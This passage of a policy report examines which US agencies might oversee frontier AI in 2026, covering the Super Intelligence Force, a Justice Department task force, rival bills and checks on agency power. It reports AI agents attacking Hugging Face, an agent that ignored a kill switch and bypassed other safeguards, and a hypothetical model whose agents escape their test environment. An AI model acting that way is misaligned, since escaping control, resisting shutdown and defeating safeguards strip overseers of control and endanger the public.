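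The companies set dates for this work only in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. A Semafor report, relayed by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the Accord as nonbinding even with these dates.

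The FTC could still enforce the promises to some extent. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor monitors its models, but the auditor sees only what the company selects, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. A phrase such as "will aim to" makes that harder, because the company can then miss a date without having made a false statement.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

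Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. His post, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, gave the force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI. It also made the force the government's contact for AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The force's four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

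| Leader | Regular job | Work on the Force | What the regular job lets him do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force and helps lead its work on the Accord | Set priorities for the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility | Lead investigations and lawsuits against companies |
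| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Leads the committee on incident reporting and response | Oversee the military's main AI office |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Leads the committee on critical infrastructure | Set hiring policy for the civil service |

None of the four leaders runs the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments. Commerce has the power that forced Anthropic to act in June, so its absence limits what they can do by themselves. Kupor's assignment is odd because CISA already works with power companies and hospitals. His own office could be more useful recruiting the AI testers that every agency lacks.

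According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He therefore has much more experience with auditors and company boards than with testing AI models. He has called AI a national security issue and rejected calls to pause its development.

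### A charter and 120 days

Trump's executive order of 29 September doesn't mention the Justice Department's task force on AI misuse, though several reports trace the task force to it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, for example, describes the order as directing the task force's formation. The order's full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, only changes the government's vocabulary and asks for a proposed legal definition.

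The Force's formal basis appears to be a charter it adopted at its first meeting on 15 October. According to the White House's account of the meeting, reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the members formally established the group for 120 days. No executive order creating it appears to be public. A charter can organize the work of officials who already answer to the president, but it can't impose a duty on a private company.

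Under its charter, the Force is to review AI risks and the current ways of reporting breaches and hacks, and to recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The charter also covers existing statutes and possible steps for Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story on the same report, lists preventing overregulation as another of the Force's purposes. The Force therefore has to both promote the industry and find its dangers, a combination that critics had objected to at the Atomic Energy Commission.

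Counted from Trump's announcement, the 120 days end on 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the charter's adoption started the clock, which would make the deadline 12 February. The Force has commissioned a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
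- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. In September he told AI executives who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The study may well recommend restraint by the companies rather than government rules.

The Force's first practical project is a system for developers to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The Force told the companies, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The system is voluntary, so it has no penalty for developers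 who stay silent.

Michael runs this reporting system, and he wrote the memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer might prefer to report an embarrassing incident elsewhere, such as to Commerce's testing center or the NSA, which are both named in the voluntary practices released the day after the Force's first meeting. Unless the Force connects these channels, a report could reach one office while another is responsible for the response.

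The White House does not appear to have published a budget or staff list for the Force. The Force's four leaders can borrow people from their own agencies, but they all have other jobs too, and Clayton became Director of National Intelligence only in August.

### What the Director of National Intelligence can order

As Director, Clayton leads the intelligence agencies, shapes their budgets and sets their priorities. He could, for example, ask them to watch for foreign spies trying to steal a model's weights, and he could warn the developer. But he has no general power to inspect an AI company, subpoena its records, fine it or delay a release. Under the June order, the director of the NSA, not Clayton, decides which models count as covered frontier models.

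Clayton has some indirect leverage through purchasing. A 2018 law lets the Director order intelligence agencies to remove or stop buying products that pose a supply chain risk. If an AI agent attacked its own customers, Clayton could use that law to make the CIA remove it, but a bank or a school could keep using it.

Surveillance law comes closest to letting the government give an AI company a direct order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has authorized only for limited periods, lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly require a communications provider to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad while it is in force. An AI company might count as a provider, in which case the government could obtain a foreign hacker's conversations with its chatbot. The government couldn't use the order to make the company retrain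 the chatbot or turn it off.

The rules for intelligence agencies also treat American companies as "US persons" and restrict what the agencies can collect about them. These rules exist partly to keep spies out of domestic policing. They would be awkward for a safety regulator, whose job would be to learn as much as possible about a few American companies.

Clayton has been fairly clear that others would handle enforcement. He told CNBC after the first meeting that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI.

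### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It organizes criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Its members come from the FBI and several department divisions, including antitrust and national security.

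A memo from the Attorney General can't create a crime or increase a penalty, so the task force enforces the laws that existed before the summer. Blanche directed it at misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminal organizations and people or companies that commit fraud or other unlawful acts. That mandate fits criminals who use AI much better than it fits an AI agent that escapes on its own.

Under the memo, prosecutors should also notify the task force when they open an investigation of an AI developer, and again before filing charges or settling, if the task force has asked for such notices. They can skip the notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety. In *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the law firm Bracewell finds no separate approval requirement, but expects that notices will tend to slow investigations and give companies'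 lawyers another place to argue their side. Officials in Washington would also learn about politically sensitive cases early enough to intervene.

The most useful part for safety may be guidance on judging companies' compliance programs, which prosecutors already consider when deciding whether to charge a company. If the guidance gave credit for monitoring agents and reporting escapes promptly, developers would have a reason to do both without a new law. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards on their systems' behavior.

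But the task force also absorbed an older one that the department had set up in January to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. Several states have imposed binding requirements to address AI risks, such as incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. If the department successfully challenged those laws and Congress passed nothing to replace them, the companies would have fewer legal duties than before the summer.

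### Homeland security in 2001 and AI in 2026

George W. Bush's Office of Homeland Security is the obvious precedent for the Force, because Bush also responded to a shock by putting a coordinator in the White House, though the two bodies differ in several ways.

| | Office of Homeland Security | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 27 days after the 9/11 attacks | About 12 weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
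| Basis | Executive Order 13228 | Trump's announcement and a charter |
| Leader | Tom Ridge, with no agency of his own | Jay Clayton, who also leads the intelligence agencies |
| Senate confirmation | None | Clayton, for his intelligence post |
| Planned life | No end date | 120 days |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

Formally, the Force is weaker than Ridge's office, since it is temporary and has no public executive order supporting it. But its leaders have more power in their regular jobs than Ridge had. Ferguson's agency can investigate a developer, and Michael can recommend that the Defense Department drop one as a supplier. If Trump wanted to punish a company after a second attack, the Force would let a few officials plan several kinds of pressure together.

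Some of the evidence fits an early stage of central control. Congress designed the FTC to act independently of the president, yet its chairman now reports to him as a leader of the Force. The Justice Department named the Force as its partner, and the White House has reportedly asked officials at Commerce's testing center to report to it informally. In December, the Force's leaders also met the companies to set dates for the Accord, as a supervisor would, although the dates aren't binding.

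As of early December, however, the Force is better described as a coordinator without power. It is set up to last only a short time, has no known funding, and must work within existing law under its charter. Its leader has assigned enforcement to others, and the administration still opposes new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings about catastrophic risks from AI alarmist and urged the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. If the administration were building a powerful central regulator, it would probably have asked Congress for money or legal powers by now.

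An extension beyond February, with permanent staff and a role for Commerce's export powers, would be good evidence that this had changed. Even if the Force closes on time, officials could still use its report. In February 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission recommended a national homeland security agency, and officials had that plan available when the September 11 attacks came seven months later. After an incident worse than the one at Hugging Face, officials could just as easily use a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers.

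## Which agency would Congress choose?

Congress would most likely choose the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill on frontier AI, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, and Anthropic's own draft bill would also put Commerce in charge. Other bills would give the job to the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that doesn't pass by early January expires with the current Congress.

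### The five main proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill came out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. That earlier draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

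| Proposal | Agency | What triggers its power | Who decides | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The department tests, but can't reject a model | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | The department | Up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order | Introduced in the House |
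| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The Secretary, with court review later | Up to $10 million a day per violation, and up to 10 years in prison | In two House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | The government, but a company could go to court | Not public | No text published by mid-September |
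| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington | Not public | Circulated to lawmakers in October |

### Testing in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 on 29 September 2025. Its current version would still place AI testing in the Energy Department. The bill's text had not changed when the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

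The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A company that hadn't complied couldn't release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway.

But the ban applies only to companies that don't take part in the tests, and the bill sets no pass mark. The department could delay a release by asking for more material, but a company that had cooperated fully could sell its model no matter how badly it had done. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, still calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would turn into active regulation. That seems likely, because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licenses or a new agency. The department would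 also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The tests would cover loss of control and attempts by a model to deceive its developers, but also threats to civil liberties and "healthy labor markets". The national laboratories have no obvious advantage in assessing whether AI will cause job losses.

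### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful models, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for those that couldn't. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser restriction in certain emergencies, and companies that ignored an order would pay up to $20 million a day.

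The requirement to build a working kill switch may matter more than the power to order its use, because an order would do little good if the company didn't know how to carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other safeguards before somebody stopped it manually.

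CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. That could take a long time, since CISA still hasn't finished the incident reporting rule that a 2022 law requires. The department may also have to wait until an incident has happened. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "cause certain catastrophic incidents". If CISA's rules followed that description, the department couldn't act on a worrying test result alone.

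### Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in the House, relies on private evaluators. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization that Commerce had licensed. An emergency would then go through these steps:

1. The evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
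2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days and is renewable if a new finding supports it.
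5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

The Secretary could also act without waiting for an evaluator. Unlike export controls, an order could stop training and internal use as well as sales. It would automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers.

The company would have to wait for a final order before going to court, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could suspend a model for 18 days, the length of the June export controls on Anthropic, and then lift the order without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it. The bill would give Commerce a much clearer legal basis than it had in June, but its decisions would not necessarily receive more scrutiny.

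The bill would also stop the rest of the government, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still give another reason, such as foreign spying. But the clause conflicts with Lieu's bill, because a shutdown order from Homeland Security would rest on much the same danger. Congress would have to change one of the bills to pass both.

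Another weakness is the bill's definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a third of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and Commerce would have to ask Congress to amend it.

Outside experts have been fairly positive. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. She had been worried about the earlier draft, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers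 to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would not block other state laws, such as those that protect children.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill appears to include funding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no section on funding for the FRONTIER Act, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department no new funds for its tests. The FRONTIER Act would need less money because developers would pay for their own evaluators, but Commerce would still have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license the evaluators and check their warnings. After Deepwater Horizon, Congress paid for a reorganization that it never wrote into law. It could do the opposite with AI by assigning an agency a job without paying for the staff.

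### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Relaying Reuters reporting, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

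The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. If companies did their own testing, the agency in charge would mostly check paperwork and need far fewer technical staff. In November Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, which suggests he doesn't expect a deal before January.

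Anthropic's draft has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to stop a release. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which would then have to take its evidence to the judge. No other agency could order a release stopped. Tom's Hardware, citing Politico, reports that the developer could pay its evaluator as long as this didn't compromise the evaluator's independence.

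Anthropic would benefit from this arrangement. If the draft had been law in June, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic described the known vulnerabilities as minor, so the department might well have failed. The draft would have helped Anthropic less in its dispute with the Defense Department, which never ordered it to withdraw a model.

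Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* also reports that the draft would override some state laws, and contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent if the draft is a strong federal law, but critics could reasonably doubt that it is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the draft a bad one. A judge is a safeguard against an official who wants to punish a company, but would also slow the government in an emergency, and Commerce would need lawyers ready to argue a highly technical case within hours.

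### One model under each proposal

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years the company has earned just over $5 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, which makes it one of the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act. On 1 March an evaluator finds that the model's agents sometimes escape their test environment and could poison a city's water by taking over its treatment plant. Nobody has been hurt. The company plans to start selling the model on 8 March, and its own engineers already use it every day.

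| Proposal | Could the government stop the sale? | Could it stop the engineers using the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only if the company hadn't cooperated with testing | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if CISA's rules count the escapes as a loss of control | Probably, on the same condition |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on the Commerce Secretary's order | Yes |
| Senate draft | Probably, on the order of whichever agency gets the power | Unclear |
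| Anthropic's draft | Yes, if a judge agreed in time | Probably not |

A law that covers only releases, and not the engineers' use, would leave the danger in place because the agents are escaping from the company's own computers. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce stop that use immediately. The Energy Department might understand the danger best, but under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it could only describe the danger in a report.

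The penalties also differ in severity. A company that earns $5 billion in three years takes in about $4.6 million a day. The Energy Department's minimum fine of $1 million would cost it about a fifth of that. A company with a very profitable model might pay rather than obey, unless a court imposed much more than the minimum. It would probably obey Commerce or Homeland Security, because a fine of $10 million a day is more than twice its daily revenue and $20 million is more than four times.

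Suppose the agents could cause $400 million in damage by disabling a payment network, without injuring anyone. Commerce couldn't act under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, because the harm is below both thresholds. The Energy Department's tests would still apply, because they depend on how much computing power went into the model. The July attack on Hugging Face also seems to have caused much less than $1 billion in damage. To suspend OpenAI's models, Commerce would have had to show that the same agents could foreseeably do far more harm.

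### How committees shape the choice

Committees usually handle a bill before the full House or Senate votes on it, and each committee oversees particular departments. Members have a reason to prefer giving control of frontier AI to a department they already oversee, because they gain influence when that department gains power and lose some if control goes elsewhere.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. The Senate sent the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and its AI testing center. Its members would have to approve a testing program in the Energy Department, which a different committee oversees. This may help explain why the bill waited a year without a vote, but the Republican leadership's reluctance to regulate AI is at least as good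 an explanation.

The FRONTIER Act would reinforce these committee boundaries. The Commerce Department would have to send each emergency order to the commerce and judiciary committees in both chambers. It wouldn't have to send the orders to the committees on homeland security, the armed forces or intelligence.

Some members want a new committee because AI falls under so many existing ones. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu had privately suggested a similar committee for the House. Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees" in a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader (Hickenlooper 2026).

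One of those candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. He also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that the joint committee wouldn't have taken over the existing committees' legislative work. Such a committee could hold hearings after an AI attack, but the existing committees would still write the law putting an agency in charge.

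Even this limited idea met resistance. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the details first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he supports a new committee. His spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

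If the existing committees stay in charge, Commerce has an advantage, because its oversight committees already have the main bills. A select committee that could write legislation would be freer to choose another agency. The House used one in 2002 to assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. The September 11 attacks had killed almost 3,000 people the year before, which made it much harder for committee chairs to defend their jurisdiction.

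### What the new majorities can do

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes, but they won't be able to pass a law alone if Trump opposes it.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
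| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Trump might well veto a strong bill, since in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". But he has reasons to accept some version of the FRONTIER Act, which would give the new emergency power to his Commerce Secretary and override some of the state AI laws that his Justice Department has set out to challenge. He would dislike the Act's clause that limits what the president can do.

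Trahan's rewrite could make the president's signature less likely. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new version might please more Democrats, but they already have enough votes to pass a bill in the House. They still need Republican votes to pass it in the Senate or to override a veto in both chambers, and they would be less likely to get those votes without the bill's Republican sponsor.

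Some Democrats want a new agency instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until Congress establishes one, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, also wants an independent AI safety agency. Others would expand the Commerce Department's role. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a testing process led by NIST, and he and two other Democratic senators have backed a permanent AI safety board in the department. Supporters of a new agency would have to win over their own colleagues and a president who opposes new regulation. None of these proposals would put the Defense Department or the NSA in charge.

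A serious incident could change the vote count. Solender notes that Congress has tended to pass big bipartisan laws after crises such as the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. In November a bipartisan group of House members, including Moran, formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. After an incident, members would probably look first for a bill that was already written. The FRONTIER Act is the most complete one, so Commerce would have an advantage over the other agencies even if its own mistakes had contributed to the incident.

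Congress could also use the annual defense bill to put an agency in charge of frontier AI, because it passes one almost every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. The AI provisions that members pushed to add this November mostly restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and the remote use of those chips. They would give Commerce more export controls to enforce but would not assign any agency to oversee frontier models. It is unclear whether another provision in the final bill will do so.

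## Who could overrule the agency that takes control?

The president could overrule any of these agencies, and since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 he can dismiss almost anyone who leads one. Judges and Congress have much less control, especially over the NSA, whose work is mostly secret, and over the export controls that the Commerce Department used to take Anthropic's models offline. A company can normally ask a judge to cancel a badly reasoned government decision, but Congress exempted export controls from the law that allows this.

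### How the agencies compare

None of the officials in charge has firm legal protection from dismissal, so the table compares the other four checks. The auditors are each department's inspector general and Congress's auditor, GAO.

| Agency | Can a company sue over its decisions? | Main committees in Congress | Can auditors see its work? | Does it have to publish its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
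| BIS | On narrow grounds | Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs | Yes | Its rules, but not its private letters |
| CAISSI | It gives no orders to challenge | Senate Commerce, House Science | Yes | No |
| NSA | Probably not over a label | Intelligence and armed services, mostly in private | Partly | No |
| Defense Department, as a buyer | Yes | Armed services | Mostly | Its contract rules, but not every ban |
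| Energy Department | Yes, if it gets power over AI | Energy and armed services | Yes | Its rules, but not nuclear secrets |
| CISA | Yes, over a demand for information | Homeland security | Mostly | Its rules and most of its directives |
| Super Intelligence Force | It gives no orders to challenge | None of its own | Unclear | No |

CAISSI and the Force have few checks, partly because they have little power. CAISSI's lack of a duty to publish already matters, because officials reportedly stopped its public reports on American models with a single instruction.

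### Why export orders are hard to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the main law for challenging a federal agency's decisions. It sets the public procedures that agencies normally follow when they write rules. It also lets a judge cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means the agency ignored important facts or gave no sensible reason.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most of the Commerce Department's export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's public procedures and from its chapter on court review. The second exemption matters more to a company that thinks the government has its facts wrong. If Lutnick had the power to send the June letter, a judge couldn't use the Act to cancel it merely because Amazon's researchers had exaggerated the danger.

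A company could still argue that the order violates the Constitution, for example by punishing it for criticizing the government. It could also argue that the Commerce Department had no power to issue the order, as Anthropic's customer Legion did in June. The Supreme Court said in a 2025 case about nuclear waste that such claims rarely succeed. Legion's claim was stronger than most because it is very doubtful that answering a prompt is an export. A company therefore has a better chance against an order that the department had no power to issue than against one that is lawful but mistaken.

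The exemption doesn't cover penalties, so if a company ignored a letter, Commerce would have to offer it a formal hearing before imposing a civil fine. But few executives would disobey just to get a hearing, since willfully breaking export law can lead to 20 years in prison.

Congress first exempted Commerce's export control decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act decades before AI companies existed. The National Academies found that the 1979 export law was the only major export control statute with this exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, called the exemption unnecessary. It recommended that Congress repeal it and design court review to interfere as little as possible with foreign policy and national security. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 law.

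The best argument for the exemption is that exports are hard to reverse. If a judge pauses a ban on selling chips to a Chinese company, the chips may be in Shanghai before the government wins its appeal. This argument is weaker for a model like Fable 5, because its developer can switch it off again. But an attacker could use the model to build something harmful during the pause, and nobody could undo that.

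Other agencies might also try to avoid public procedures. The Act's rules on publishing proposals don't apply to military or foreign affairs functions. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that controlling the movement of technology across US borders is a foreign affairs function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves how broadly that exception applies.

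### Secret evidence

A company that gets into court may still not learn why the government acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) lets the bureau give classified evidence privately to the judge. The company's engineers then can't point out errors in that evidence, such as a test that used the wrong version of their model.

The government can go further by claiming the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case entirely. If the company can't make its argument without that evidence, the judge may dismiss the case. The Supreme Court established the modern version of the privilege in 1953, after a military plane crash killed several civilians. The Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report from the victims' widows, and the justices did not read the report before deciding. When the report became public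 decades later, the families said it described a badly maintained plane and contained no military secrets.

Courts might never review the NSA's decision to label a system a covered frontier model. Under the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, they usually review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. The label has none, so a judge would probably dismiss a developer's lawsuit over it. If Commerce then used the label to justify an export letter, the company could challenge the letter, but the NSA's evidence behind it would be secret.

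### Committees and auditors

The congressional intelligence committees can see information that courts and companies can't. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", so a senator on one of them could ask to see the NSA's benchmark and threshold. But members generally can't tell the public what they learn. Starting in 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted a surveillance law, but he couldn't say how. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents.

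Commerce gets much more public scrutiny, including July's open hearing on the Anthropic letter. On 19 November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, as Lau and colleagues report. Committees can therefore make BIS's confidential files public, but this disclosure came six months after the period it covered. The president must also notify committees before changing the export regulations, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*. An is-informed letter doesn't change the regulations, so it doesn't seem to require this notice.

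Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, but officials can often delay complying for a long time. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an agency's order only by passing a bill and sending it to the president, so a president who supported the order could veto the bill. Congress can avoid this problem by passing a law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, that makes emergency orders expire unless the agency renews them.

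Inspectors general can demand documents from their own departments. The Defense Secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating some intelligence matters, but he has to tell Congress. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she didn't reinstate them.

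The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent of the president because it belongs to Congress. It can sue most agencies for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It usually works too slowly to help during an emergency, and it can only recommend changes.

### Why a new commission wouldn't be independent

Congress used to protect some regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably reaches most commissions that write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies.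 A new AI commission would need at least some of those powers, so the president could probably dismiss its members without such a reason.

In a separate case the same day, the court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission opened in 2027 would lack.

Before the ruling, Trump had already used this power to dismiss General Timothy Haugh, the NSA's director, in April 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. A president who disliked the threshold an NSA director set could dismiss the director the same day.

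*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new AI security agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. Rasser published the proposal more than three weeks after *Slaughter*, but fixed terms give little protection if the president can end them early. His other safeguards would still work, including written findings, GAO reviews and a date on which the agency closes unless Congress renews it.

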